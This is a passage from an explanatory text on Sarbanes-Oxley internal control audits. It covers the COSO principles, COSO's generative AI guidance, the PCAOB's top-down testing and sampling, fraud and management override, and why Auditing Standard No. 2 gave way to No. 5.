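Most of the principles are so general that hardly anyone would disagree with them, and it is not obvious how a company could clearly fail one. Suppose the pump maker's only expert on revenue accounting resigns in November, and a temporary accountant from a consulting firm handles the year-end work. The wording of principle 4 does not settle whether the principle is functioning. One assessor might conclude that it is not, because a company committed to competent staff would not depend on one person, while another might conclude that it is, because management found a qualified replacement within two weeks.

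COSO accepts that assessors need judgment and argues that the framework must be general because it has to serve organizations of every size and type, including charities and government bodies. A small organization's controls can be informal and still effective. A rule that every company must employ at least three revenue accountants would produce consistent answers, but it would be too strict for a firm with forty employees and perhaps too weak for a multinational. Management could also satisfy the rule without hiring competent accountants.

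The SEC's requirements also leave room for disagreement. A framework has to allow only "reasonably consistent" measurement. In its guidance on Section 404, SEC (2007) added that "reasonable" covers a range of appropriate conduct and does not imply a single conclusion or method. Two competent assessors can therefore both comply with the rules and still disagree about the temporary accountant.

This defense explains why the principles are general, but not how assessors reach a verdict. In practice, they rely largely on the definition of a material weakness. Both assessors would have to ask which entries the temporary accountant made, how large they were, who reviewed them, and whether a material misstatement could reasonably have gone undetected. Those questions are narrower than whether the company is committed to competence, and evidence can help answer them. The COSO framework is more useful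 for preventing omissions, since it requires the assessor to consider staffing. It meets the SEC's test of completeness more convincingly than its test of consistency.

Answers to the narrower questions were not uniform at first either, given the trouble companies and auditors had with materiality in the first year. The PCAOB guide also cites a 2005 observation by the research firm Glass Lewis that the number of reported control deficiencies rose significantly as the deadline for the first auditor reports approached, even though many chief executives and chief financial officers had earlier certified that their controls were effective.

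This could mean that "effective" was flexible enough for officers to give the answer they preferred until an auditor was about to check it. But companies also tested their controls much more thoroughly in the months before the deadline, so many officers may have learned of problems they had missed. The Glass Lewis observation is not a proper test of consistency, which would require giving the same evidence to several assessors and comparing their conclusions.

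### Other accepted frameworks

In 2003, the SEC named two other suitable frameworks: the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants' *Guidance on Assessing Control*, whose criteria are known as CoCo, and the *Turnbull Report*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Foreign companies with US-traded shares could therefore use criteria they might already know from home. Some foreign frameworks do not require management to declare whether its controls are effective, but a company that uses one of them for Section 404 must still make that declaration.

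The SEC later encouraged the development of more alternatives. The Institute of Management Accountants (IMA) responded with draft guidance that it said would address the "pain points" of companies under Sarbanes-Oxley, with more flexible assessments and lower costs. Companies could use the guidance with COSO, CoCo or British criteria. IMA is one of COSO's five sponsors, so its response suggests that even an organization behind the framework thought companies needed more help using it. Discussing smaller companies' difficulties with the new rules, SEC (2005) mentioned that COSO had also set up a task force at the request of the SEC's staff.

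The auditor must use the same framework as management. This probably helps keep most US companies with COSO, because a company that chose another framework would need an auditor who was ready to apply it.

### Guidance on generative AI

Companies have begun to use generative AI, software that produces new text, code or images, in the accounting processes that Section 404 covers. In February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), which explains how to apply the 17 principles to this software. The guidance uses the same framework that auditors apply in control audits. A 2021 COSO publication on AI had used COSO's separate framework for enterprise risk management, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*.

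COSO's GenAI guidance does not change the criteria. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the guidance is not a formal framework or an update to the 2013 version, and that it does not set required controls. A company that ignores the guidance but controls its AI well in some other way can still meet the criteria for effective ICFR.

Some principles become harder to follow when software gives variable answers and its vendor can change it. Principle 9 requires a company to identify changes that could affect its controls. If a vendor updates a model, a control may behave differently even though nobody at the company has changed it. Emett therefore recommends assessing such changes before they affect operations. Under principle 11, the company should limit who can change the model version and the prompts (the written instructions given to the model) and record approvals, as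 it would for other system settings.

For ICFR, the most useful part of the guidance is its working definition of reliance on AI. Management relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of its evidence that a control is well designed or works. Suppose the system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the system's results, the company relies on the AI. If an employee repeats the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review, the company does not rely on the AI. A company that does should keep the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

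In one of the guidance's examples, an accounting team used AI to estimate accruals (expenses that a company records before the bill arrives) from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system failed to record the monthly expense. Staff noticed the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected, and it contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a review of the system's logic at each monthly close, and limits beyond which a person must investigate a difference.

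Emett also suggests that companies may have to redefine control failure, because generative AI does not always give the same answer. A company might set tolerances for accuracy, bias, data leakage and the pace of model changes instead of using a simple pass or fail. Controls that people perform can already count as effective despite occasional lapses. But a flaw in a model can affect every transaction it handles, while one employee's slip usually affects only a few. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring if the errors all fall on the same type of contract.

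The tolerances also depend on measurements the company can trust. The guidance lists confidence scores, accuracy dashboards and logs as examples of evidence, and KPMG warns that companies will have to validate these too. A model's high confidence in a match is weak evidence for an auditor until someone has checked how often its high-confidence matches are correct.

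## How the auditor selects and tests controls

A large company has far more controls than an auditor could test in a year. The PCAOB's AS 2201, which replaced a more demanding standard in 2007, therefore prescribes a top-down approach. The auditor starts with the financial statements, identifies where a material misstatement could arise, and works down to the controls that should stop it. She reasons in this order but may do the work in a different one. She can skip any control whose failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement.

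Suppose she audits a larger pump manufacturer than the one in the earlier examples. This one has revenue of $500 million and pre-tax income of $40 million. For this example, we assume she sets materiality at 5 percent of pre-tax income, or $2 million.

### Fraud risk and management override

Controls are usually less effective at preventing fraud than at preventing honest mistakes, so the auditor considers fraud risk from the start. PCAOB's *AS 2110*, the standard on risk assessment, requires the auditor to presume a risk of fraud in revenue and to always treat management override of controls as a fraud risk.

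Management override occurs when managers bypass controls that otherwise work. Suppose the pump company is heading for a profit of $37 million, and the chief executive's bonus depends on reaching $40 million. On 3 January, while the December books are still open, the finance chief adds $3 million to revenue with a journal entry (a direct entry in the ledger) that has no order, customer or shipment behind it. The credit approval and the shipping match still work, so an auditor who tests only those controls will find nothing wrong.

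In the ICFR audit, the auditor therefore has to evaluate whether the company has controls against management override. These controls may cover late or unusual journal entries, dealings with related parties, major estimates, and the pressures that tempt managers to falsify results. At the pump company, the ledger might reject any manual entry that a second person has not approved. This control is weak if the approver reports to the finance chief. A stronger control would be for internal audit to send the audit committee a list of all large entries made after year-end, because the finance chief does not control who reads the list.

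The audit of the financial statements adds three procedures, listed in PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources*. The auditor examines journal entries, reviews accounting estimates for bias, and evaluates the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. She must test some journal entries even if the controls over them work well. According to *AS 2401*, PCAOB's fraud standard, suspicious entries often involve rarely used accounts, round numbers, little explanation, or people who do not normally make entries. The $3 million entry would match several of these. For estimates, she compares last year's estimate with the actual result. If the company expected $1.5 million in warranty claims and paid $2.6 million, she asks whether management deliberately chose a low figure.

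The PCAOB acknowledges that these procedures have a serious limit. Employees who collude can give the auditor false evidence that controls work, and auditors are not trained to authenticate documents. If a warehouse manager forges shipping records, the shipping match will work as designed and still approve the false invoices. Most of the evidence in a control audit comes from the company's own records and staff, so a clean result is much stronger evidence against careless errors than against collusion.

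### Entity-level controls

Entity-level controls apply across the whole company. Depending on how she evaluates them, the auditor may test other controls more or less. She must always evaluate the control environment and the period-end process the company uses to turn its ledger into published financial statements.

Testing an entity-level control can replace other tests only if the control is precise enough. A code of conduct influences how employees behave, but it will not catch a particular wrong invoice. Internal audit might check that every factory reconciles its bank accounts. This check could reveal that a factory has stopped doing so, which might let the auditor test fewer reconciliations herself, but it would not find an error in the cash balance.

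Some entity-level controls are precise enough to catch misstatements directly. Suppose the finance chief multiplies headcount by contract wages every month and investigates if recorded payroll differs by more than $50,000. Differences too small to trigger an investigation could total at most $600,000 a year, well under materiality. If this control works, the auditor does not have to test other controls for the same risk.

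His comparison of monthly sales with the budget is much less precise. Sales average about $42 million a month, and he asks questions only when they miss the budget by more than 10 percent. False sales of $4 million could go unnoticed, so the auditor has to look for other controls over revenue.

### Which accounts are in scope

An account is significant if it could reasonably contain a misstatement that is material, alone or together with others. The auditor considers its size, but also its complexity, its exposure to fraud, the volume of transactions, any related parties, and changes since last year. At the pump company, she might decide as follows:

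| Account | Recorded amount | In scope? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | Yes | Size and presumed fraud risk |
| Payroll | $110 million | Yes | Size and number of payments |
| Inventory | $90 million | Yes | Size, and parts may be missing or obsolete |
| Receivables | $70 million | Yes | Size, and some customers may not pay |
| Warranty liability | $1.5 million | Yes | The true cost could be much higher |
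| Loan to a director's company | $0.9 million | Yes | Related party, and the company may have guaranteed other debts |
| Prepaid insurance | $0.8 million | No | One simple calculation, with little room for a large error |

The warranty liability is in scope even though its recorded balance is below materiality. A company can overstate an account by no more than the recorded amount, but it can understate one by much more. If a faulty seal will cost $5 million in repairs and the company has recorded only $1.5 million, it has understated the liability and overstated its profit by $3.5 million.

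The auditor makes these decisions as if the company had no controls. Otherwise she could drop revenue from the audit because its controls looked good, without testing them.

One account can also contain very different risks. If $50 million of the revenue comes from service contracts that last several years, the shipping match does not ensure that the company records that revenue in the right year. The auditor needs to find other controls for that part.

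For each significant account, she then identifies the relevant assertions. An assertion is a claim that the company implicitly makes when it publishes a figure, and the standard lists five kinds. By reporting receivables of $70 million, the company claims that:

- the customers really owe this money (existence or occurrence);
- no receivables are missing from the total (completeness);
- the amount makes proper allowance for customers who will not pay (valuation or allocation);
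- the company still owns the receivables and has not, for example, sold them to a bank (rights and obligations);
- the statements classify and describe them properly (presentation and disclosure).

An assertion is relevant if it could reasonably be wrong by enough to matter. If the pump company has never sold receivables or pledged them for a loan, the auditor may decide that ownership is not a relevant assertion and concentrate on existence and valuation.

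### Companies with several locations

The auditor chooses the significant accounts from the consolidated statements, which combine all parts of the company, and then decides where to test. The PCAOB lets the auditor ignore locations only if they pose no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement, individually or together. Suppose the pump company has two factories, a subsidiary in Portugal with $44 million in sales, and ten sales offices with $600,000 each. Even if all of one office's sales were fake, the amount would not be material, but the ten offices together sell $6 million, so the auditor also has to consider them as a group.

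She may not have to visit them. For lower-risk locations, she can first see whether an entity-level control, such as headquarters' monthly review of every office's sales and bank records, gives her enough evidence. In Portugal, she might test only the controls over a specific risk, such as sales through agents who can return unsold pumps. She should vary her work at the locations from year to year, which makes it harder for local managers to predict what she will check.

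### From "what could go wrong" to the controls

For each relevant assertion, the auditor asks "what could go wrong?" Revenue might include sales to customers who do not exist, sales of pumps that were still in the warehouse on 31 December, or the finance chief's journal entry. She needs answers this specific to choose a control.

The best way to find these points is often a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction to the ledger, as with the $40,000 sale earlier. At each important step, she asks employees what the procedure requires. She should also ask about other cases. A billing clerk might mention that a supervisor can release an invoice without a shipping record when the warehouse system is down. Even if this didn't happen with this order, it is a way around the shipping match, so she has to find out who uses it and who reviews its use.

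The auditor selects controls that together sufficiently reduce the risk of misstatement in each assertion. One control can cover several assertions, and if two controls address the same risk equally well, she can test just one. Her selection does not depend on whether the company calls a control preventive, detective or "key".

### Design and operation

The auditor tests each selected control for design effectiveness, or whether it would work if competent people with the right authority carried it out as prescribed. If the shipping match compares order numbers but not quantities, a customer could receive ten pumps and be invoiced for a hundred, even if the match runs as designed every time. A walkthrough that includes questions, observation and document inspection is usually enough to judge design.

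She also tests operating effectiveness, which means whether people in fact carry out the control that way and are competent to do so. There are four kinds of test, which the PCAOB ranks by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. For the monthly bank reconciliation, from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Inquiry: she asks the accountant how he does the reconciliation.
2. Observation: she watches him do it, though he may be more careful than usual that day.
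3. Inspection: she looks at the signed reconciliations for several months. A signature shows that someone signed, which is not quite the same as checking.
4. Re-performance: she repeats a reconciliation from the bank statement and the ledger, and sees whether she gets the same result.

The auditor can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. An accountant who is asked about a control might lie, or he might describe the procedure in the manual and honestly believe that he follows it. Some controls, such as the way senior managers respond to bad news, leave few documents, so the auditor has to test them by combining inquiry with observation and whatever records exist.

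The auditor needs more evidence for riskier controls. A control is riskier if it requires difficult judgments, the account has a history of errors, or the person who performs the control has recently changed. The auditor usually needs less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.

### Automated controls and the systems behind them

If software performs the shipping match, it processes every ordinary invoice the same way, so repeating the same test many times adds little. The auditor instead has to know that nobody has changed the program or its data, which depends on IT general controls. These controls govern changes to programs, access to systems and data, and the running of the computers. They rarely prevent a misstatement directly, but many automated controls depend on them. For example, a programmer who can both change the price list and post invoices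 can bypass the company's segregation of duties.

When IT general controls work, the auditor can use benchmarking. She tests the shipping match thoroughly in one year. In later years, instead of repeating the full test, she checks that the program has not changed and that the general controls are still effective. This works best for stable purchased software that the company cannot modify. After some time she has to test the program again, because the business may have changed even if the code has not. For example, a control designed only for positive amounts may stop working when the company begins to issue credit notes.

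Software also lets auditors analyze a whole year's records instead of just a sample. The PCAOB has amended its standards to address this kind of analysis (Federal Register, 2024). At the pump company, the auditor could compare every invoice with every shipping record. If the records are genuine and all agree, she has strong evidence about the recorded sales. But accurate sales figures do not prove that the match works.

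### What a sample of 25 proves

Many controls are manual, and the auditor usually tests these by examining a sample. Suppose the credit department approves 20,000 orders a year. The auditor picks 25 at random, re-performs the checks, and finds that every approval was proper.

If the control fails at a rate *p*, each order she picks has a chance of 1 − *p* of showing no failure, and the chance that all 25 are clean is (1 − *p*)^25. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3 percent. A clean sample therefore lets her say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 11 percent.

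The same formula gives the limits for other clean samples:

| Items tested, no failures | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 59 | 3.8% | 5.0% |

A sample of 25 is near the low end of what large firms use. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the national offices of the Big 4 and two other international firms. Most of those that gave figures aimed for 90 to 95 percent confidence, planned for no failures, and tolerated a failure rate of 5 to 10 percent, which leads to samples of 22 to 59 items. The survey does not show how well audit teams follow these policies.

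*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, gives similar figures. An auditor might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent if the sample is her main evidence about the control, and 10 percent or more if she also has other tests. In the standard's example, a sample of 60 items with no failures supports the conclusion that the control's failure rate is within 5 percent, while a sample with two or more failures probably does not.

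The calculation assumes random selection, but five of the six firms let auditors choose items haphazardly, meaning without a deliberate pattern or a random method. Only one of the five said it required a larger sample to compensate. Auditors who choose haphazardly may avoid thick files or awkward customers, and the calculation doesn't adjust for that bias.

The auditor also has to sample from the right list. If she starts with recorded invoices and looks for shipping records, she can find sales that did not happen, but she has to start with the shipping records to find shipments that nobody billed. If she cannot test an item because its approval record is missing, she ordinarily counts it as a failure, so missing records do not help the company.

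One failure in 25 raises the upper limit on the control's failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, to almost 18 percent. The auditor can then test more items, look for another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control is ineffective. Two of the firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed let auditors double the sample and accept the control if they find no more failures. Another firm usually does not do this, because it expects to find more failures. Doubling the sample also makes an unreliable control more likely to pass. A control that fails 10 percent of the time has about a 7 percent chance of passing a test of 25 items, and about a 9 percent chance if the auditor tests another 25 after a single failure.

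### Why auditors accept such small samples

A limit of 11 percent looks far too high for a company with $500 million in sales. If the credit approval control failed at that rate, about $56 million in sales could go through without a proper check, which is 28 times materiality.

However, a failed control does not always produce a misstatement. Most orders that skip the credit check still come from real customers who pay. If 2 percent of the unchecked sales were bad, the error would be about $1.1 million, which is below materiality. The PCAOB also expects misstatements to be rarer than control failures.

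Several controls may also cover the same risk. A false customer might have to get past the credit approval, a supervisor's review of new customer accounts, and follow-up on unpaid invoices by an employee outside the sales department. Suppose each control fails 11.3 percent of the time and the failures are independent. Two controls would both fail on about 1.3 percent of sales, and all three on about 0.14 percent, or roughly $700,000 of sales. The auditor does not need enough evidence for a separate opinion on each control, because her opinion is about the company's internal control as a whole.

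This argument depends heavily on the controls failing independently. If the same overworked supervisor performs two of them, both may fail in the same week. If all three rely on the same false customer record, they may all miss the same sale. The chief executive may also be able to override all three with one instruction. An auditor who relies on the overlap has to test every control she includes in it and cannot skip any as redundant.

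When two controls depend on each other, the procedure they form fails more often than either control alone. Suppose one clerk lists shipments that have no invoices and another investigates the list. If either clerk fails, the error stays in the accounts. If each fails 11.3 percent of the time, the combined procedure fails about 21 percent of the time. Under the sampling standard, the auditor should therefore evaluate such controls as a single procedure.

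The auditor's own tests of the figures provide another layer of protection, but only for the financial statements. AS 2315 describes this with a formula, which it offers as a planning aid:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk the auditor will accept that a material misstatement remains after her work. IR is the risk that one arises, CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, AP is the risk that her comparisons and similar tests miss it, and TD is the risk that her detailed tests miss it.

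Suppose the auditor accepts a final risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk (IR) at 100 percent. If the controls would miss half of the misstatements and her comparisons would miss 30 percent of those that get past the controls, her detailed tests can miss up to a third of what remains, since 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.33. If she cannot rely on the controls at all, the detailed tests can miss only about 17 percent, so she needs a larger sample.

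The auditor cannot use this formula to excuse weak controls in her opinion on internal control over financial reporting. The PCAOB does not count her procedures as part of the company's internal control, so for that opinion only the company's own controls can compensate for a weak one.

### Using other people's work

Besides the work of internal auditors, the auditor may use tests by other employees and by outsiders who work for management or the audit committee. The more competent and objective these people are, the more of their work she can use. If their competence or objectivity is very low, she cannot use their work. For example, a sales manager who understands the credit system perfectly cannot test credit approval for her, because he wants the orders to go through.

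How much the auditor uses other people's work also depends on the risk. She might use internal audit's tests of routine payroll controls but test the controls over late journal entries herself. She uses walkthroughs or other procedures to understand where misstatements could arise, and these require so much judgment that she must either do them herself or supervise the people who help her.

Companies also hire outside firms to do some of their processing. If a payroll firm calculates the pump company's wages, the payroll firm's controls can form part of the pump company's ICFR. The auditor can rely on a report by the payroll firm's own auditor, but only if that auditor tested whether the controls operated and didn't merely describe them. She also checks which period the report covers and whether the pump company carries out its own responsibilities, such as promptly telling the payroll firm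 when an employee leaves. She remains responsible for her opinion and may not refer to the other auditor's report in it.

### From the tests to the opinion

Auditors often test controls before year-end, although the opinion applies to the last day of the year. If the auditor tested the credit approval in September, she must decide what further evidence she needs for October to December, a step called roll-forward. What she needs depends on the risk of the control, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap, and any changes since the test. If the company replaced its order system in November, the September tests provide little evidence about the new one.

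If the risk of change is low, inquiry alone may be enough for the roll-forward. This is consistent with the rule against relying on inquiry alone, because the auditor already has stronger evidence from September and is only updating it. But for some controls, the evidence about the final months may be little more than an employee's word.

In later years, the auditor can use what she learned in earlier audits and may test low-risk controls less. She should still vary the timing and type of her tests so that the company cannot predict them.

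The auditor forms her opinion from all the evidence, including internal audit's reports and any errors she found in the figures. Suppose every control she sampled passed, but her own calculation shows that the warranty liability is $2.5 million too low, and nobody at the company noticed. She has to determine which control should have caught the error, and whether it was missing, badly designed or poorly performed.

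If the Portuguese subsidiary refuses to show the auditor its contracts with agents, and she cannot get the evidence another way, she must disclaim an opinion or withdraw because of this scope limitation, even if every control at the factories passed. She must tell management and the audit committee in writing that she cannot complete the audit satisfactorily. She can issue the disclaimer as soon as she concludes this, without more testing.

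When the SEC allows management to leave an entity out of its assessment, the auditor may leave it out too and still give an opinion, provided the audit report discloses the exclusion.

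## Why Auditing Standard No. 2 was replaced by No. 5

For the first three years of control audits, until 2007, auditors followed the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), which required more work than the current standard and gave them less freedom to choose controls by risk. The SEC approved AS 2 on 17 June 2004. It applied to larger companies whose fiscal years ended on or after 15 November, so auditors had about five months to learn a new kind of audit. Companies soon complained that they were paying for tests of controls that could hardly matter. In December 2006 the PCAOB accepted much of this criticism and proposed the standard that became Auditing Standard No. 5 (AS 5), now numbered AS 2201.

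### What AS 2 required

AS 2, published in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), required auditors to give two opinions on internal control, one on whether management's assessment was fairly stated and one on the controls themselves. The two opinions could look odd together, because if a company's management correctly reported a material weakness, the auditor gave a clean opinion on the assessment and an adverse opinion on the controls in the same report.

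Under Auditing Standard No. 2, the auditor also had to evaluate how management had reached its conclusion, including which controls it had tested, how it had tested them, and what it had documented. Inadequate documentation of a control's design counted as a deficiency, even if the control worked. Management could not use the auditor's tests as a basis for its assessment, so the company and its auditor often had to test the same control separately.

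The scope rules included accounts that posed little risk. AS 2 gives the example of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Suppose the pump maker owns $120 million of machinery and buys six machines a year. An auditor of the financial statements might look at the six invoices, recalculate the depreciation, and ignore the controls. For the control audit, she would also need evidence about the controls over buying, recording and depreciating the machines, because the account's size made it significant.

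Under Auditing Standard No. 2, the auditor had to perform at least one walkthrough for each major class of transactions. If a pump maker had significant sales both through salespeople and through a website, she had to trace one sale of each kind to the ledger. She had to do this herself because the work required so much judgment. At companies with several locations, her tests had to cover a large portion of their operations.

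Auditing Standard No. 2 also required the auditor's own work to provide the "principal evidence" for her opinion. She could not use other people's work to reduce her testing of the control environment. Every year, she needed evidence about controls over every relevant assertion in every significant account, even if nothing had changed since a clean result the year before.

AS 2 was flexible in places, though. For controls over depreciation, it let auditors use the work of competent and objective employees "to a large extent (perhaps entirely)". It also did not generally require auditors to test redundant controls or to look for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. Much of what AS 5 later emphasized was already in AS 2, alongside stricter requirements.

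### Why auditors tested low-risk controls

Compliance Week quotes the PCAOB's finding that some auditors did not use other people's work as much as AS 2 allowed. AS 2's strict rules therefore explain only part of the excess auditing.

Auditors had good reason to be cautious. If an auditor does not test a control and it later turns out to have let a fraud through, she may have to defend that choice to a PCAOB inspector or in court, whereas the company pays for any unnecessary testing. Because the standard was new and auditors had little experience with it, testing was usually the safer choice.

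Several phrases in AS 2 made this worse, because cautious readers could take them to require more than the PCAOB had intended. A material weakness involved a "more than remote" likelihood of a material misstatement, and some auditors and companies read that threshold as much lower than the PCAOB did. There were also concerns that auditors had read AS 2 as an instruction to look for smaller defects than they would in the audit of the annual statements.

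Treasury & Risk's *SEC Approves PCAOB Auditing Standard 5* (2007) estimated that, before AS 5, perhaps 10 percent of the large companies covered by the Act had pushed for a risk-based approach, which concentrates on a company's larger risks. In many cases their auditors refused, even though the PCAOB had hinted that the approach was reasonable. A hint gave auditors little protection if an inspector later disagreed. During the consultation on AS 5, some commenters predicted that auditors would not change their methods until they were confident that inspections would have the same focus.

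### What the PCAOB found

The PCAOB and the SEC held roundtables in April 2005 and May 2006 with companies, auditors, investor groups and others. After the first, the PCAOB issued guidance urging auditors to combine the two audits and concentrate on risk. The guidance addressed the scope of the audit and the amount of testing, which the PCAOB considered the main causes of the cost, according to Accounting Today's *Guidance on Auditing Standard No. 2 Expected to Lower 404 Compliance Costs*.

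In November 2005 the PCAOB reported that some audits in the first year "were not as effective or efficient" as AS 2 intended (quoted in IAS Plus, *PCAOB report on audits of internal controls*, 2005). The PCAOB considered an audit effective if it achieved the objectives in its standards, and efficient if it did so with the least effort and resources (PCAOB, 2006).

The finding on walkthroughs shows how an audit could fail on both counts. Some auditors had tested each control on a different transaction, when they should have followed one transaction through the whole process. At the pump maker, such an auditor would check the credit approval on one order, the shipping match on a second and the ledger entry on a third. Each control might look fine, but she would not see whether the price on an approved order matched the price on its invoice. She could have learned that by following one order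 instead of selecting three.

In 2006 the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine whether audits were efficient as well as effective. Compliance Week reported that they looked at portions of about 275 audits. Some auditors still did not fully integrate the audit of internal control with the audit of the financial statements, or did not work from the top down. Some ignored other people's work that could have saved time. Some assessed risk for a whole account rather than for each assertion. An auditor who rates receivables as high-risk because customers may not pay might then test ownership of the receivables just as heavily, even if the company has never sold any.

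The inspectors also found that audits had become more efficient since the first year. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2007) attributes the improvement to experience and to the end of the initial time pressure. Some of the excess work was therefore disappearing while AS 2 was still in force.

### What companies and investors wanted

In the speech *Auditor Oversight, Corporate Boards and the Benefit for our Capital Markets*, the PCAOB's chairman said that nearly all the chief executives he had spoken to thought the internal control framework had made their companies better, and nearly all also thought that the added cost so far had exceeded the added benefit. These were private conversations, and chief executives can see the cost of controls more easily than the frauds they prevent. But Accounting Today's *PCAOB Votes to Ease Burden of 404 Testing* reported that the PCAOB itself had acknowledged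 that the benefits came at an unnecessarily high cost. The cost was also becoming an urgent issue for smaller companies, because the SEC planned to require their first control audits for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2008.

The PCAOB received 175 comment letters on its proposed standard, and a large majority were generally supportive. The accounting profession also backed it through the Center for Audit Quality (2007), which then had about 800 member firms. The adopting release for the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) describes where commenters disagreed.

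Companies and investors disagreed most clearly about rotation. Many companies wanted auditors to test some important controls in turn instead of every year, at least in low-risk areas. An auditor might test payroll controls one year and bank reconciliations the next. Many investors accepted a risk-based audit but opposed rotation, mainly because they feared it would lower audit quality.

The PCAOB sided with the investors. It argued that in an audit of the financial statements, control tests supplement the auditor's direct tests of the figures, but in the control audit they are the sole basis for the annual opinion that the Act requires. It added that even if a control's design has not changed, the auditor has to test it to some extent to know whether people still carry it out. This argument is strong for manual controls, because an accountant can grow careless without anyone rewriting the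 procedure. It is weaker for unchanged software, where AS 5 allows the auditor to replace the full yearly test with benchmarking.

Auditing Standard No. 5 gave companies part of what they wanted. A walkthrough might now be enough for a low-risk control if past results were good and there had been no relevant changes.

The PCAOB also rejected the narrow reading of Section 404(b) that some commenters still favored, in which the auditor would review only management's assessment process. Others objected to the risk-based approach because auditors had often applied it badly in financial statement audits. The PCAOB replied that ignoring risk was also dangerous, since the first audits under AS 2 had shown that auditors could overlook the riskiest areas among all the others. It also agreed to review its standards on risk assessment.

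Commenters disagreed about how much warning the control audits had provided. Some said auditors found material weaknesses before any material misstatement had occurred. Others said auditors often recognized the weakness only after finding the misstatement. If the second group was right, many of the extra tests had not served their main purpose, but comment letters are weak evidence of how often this happened.

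### The two standards compared

The PCAOB adopted AS 5 on 24 May 2007, and the SEC approved it unanimously on 25 July. It became mandatory for fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2007, and auditors could use it earlier.

| Subject | AS 2 (2004) | AS 5 (2007) | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | One on management's assessment and one on the controls, plus an evaluation of management's process | One, on the controls | The extra opinion was redundant and caused confusion about the auditor's work |
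| Significant accounts | Size could bring in a low-risk account that the auditor of the statements would leave out | The same accounts as in the audit of the statements | Attention should go to the areas of highest risk |
| Walkthroughs | At least one for each major class of transactions, by the auditor herself | Four objectives that the auditor must meet, often through a walkthrough; she may supervise helpers | Some auditors may have met the requirement without achieving its purpose |
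| Several locations | Tests cover a large portion of operations | Tests depend on the risk at the locations | The choice of locations should follow from the risk assessment |
| Other people's work | The auditor's own work provides the principal evidence | No such minimum; use depends on risk, competence and objectivity | The old rule hindered the integration of the two audits |
| Earlier years | Evidence about every relevant assertion each year | The same, but past results can justify less testing | An unchanged control with a good record may pose less risk |
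| Entity-level controls | Tests of these alone cannot support the opinion | A precise enough control can replace other tests for the same risk | Auditors needed clearer direction on when these controls reduce testing |
| Evidence for one control | A high level of assurance that the control works | Varies with the risk of the control | The opinion is about internal control as a whole |
| Likelihood in the definition of a material weakness | "More than remote" | "Reasonable possibility" | Same threshold, but readers had misunderstood the old wording |

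The 2006 proposal would have reduced the walkthrough requirement to one for each significant process, so the pump maker's website sales and other sales might have shared one. The final standard instead requires the auditor to understand how transactions flow, find the points where a material misstatement could arise, and identify the controls that address those points and those that protect assets. She may use a method other than a walkthrough if it works as well.

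AS 5 also directs more attention to some areas, including fraud. Commenters thought the proposal did not emphasize fraud enough, so the PCAOB moved fraud risk close to the beginning of the standard, identified management fraud as an area of higher risk, and listed the types of controls that might address it.

It is hard to write a rule against unnecessary audit work. The proposed AS 5 told the auditor to test "only" those controls that were important to her conclusion. Commenters pointed out that an auditor who tested a control that later proved unimportant would then have violated the standard. The PCAOB agreed that it should not set a maximum amount of work and removed the sentence. AS 5 therefore lets a cautious auditor test nearly as much as before.

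### Why management received guidance in the same year

The SEC proposed its guidance for management in December 2006, within days of the PCAOB's proposal. According to WilmerHale's *SEC and PCAOB Propose SOX 404 Relief Measures, Extend Compliance Dates*, the guidance was meant to help management make its yearly evaluation more cost-effective and more focused on risk.

Changing only the rules for management or only the rules for auditors would have achieved much less. AS 2 listed what the auditor had to look for in management's process, so companies had good reason to treat that list as their own instructions. If management had adopted a leaner process while AS 2 remained in force, the auditor might have judged it inadequate and been unable to give a clean opinion. If the PCAOB had changed only the audit, companies could have gone on documenting and testing low-risk controls out of habit.

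Many commenters asked the two agencies to align their texts more closely. The final versions use the same definition of a material weakness, the same indicators that one may exist, and the same term for entity-level controls. The agencies let the procedures for managers and auditors differ because managers see their controls at work every day. A finance chief who reviews the bank reconciliations each month already has some evidence about them, while an auditor who visits a few times a year has to collect it.

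### Less work on low risks or less work in general

AS 5 was meant to shift audit effort from areas like a pump maker's machinery to areas like late journal entries. A lower audit fee does not show that this happened, because an auditor can also save money by doing less testing in both areas.

The changes in the standard could have produced either result. The new rules on accounts, locations and earlier years reduce work mainly where risk is low. But auditors could stop evaluating management's process at every company, regardless of risk, and those who did lost some evidence about how well the controls were designed. The end of the principal evidence rule falls between these two cases, because auditors must still do more of the work themselves as risk increases.

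A comparison of fees before and after 2007 also has to separate the effect of the new standard from that of experience. Audits were already becoming more efficient under AS 2, and the SEC's guidance and the inspectors' new emphasis on efficiency encouraged this further. Comparing companies within the same years is more informative. If AS 5 worked as intended, fees should have fallen more at companies with a low risk of fraud than at those with a high risk, and auditors should not have become worse at finding material weaknesses.

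The results of Standard No. 5 depended heavily on auditors' judgment of risk, which some commenters had doubted from the start. Around 2013, audit firms were responding to PCAOB inspectors' criticism of their control audits, and the firms' effort later rose again. This may mean some auditors had cut necessary work along with unnecessary work, but the inspectors may also have become more demanding.

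## How control deficiencies are classified

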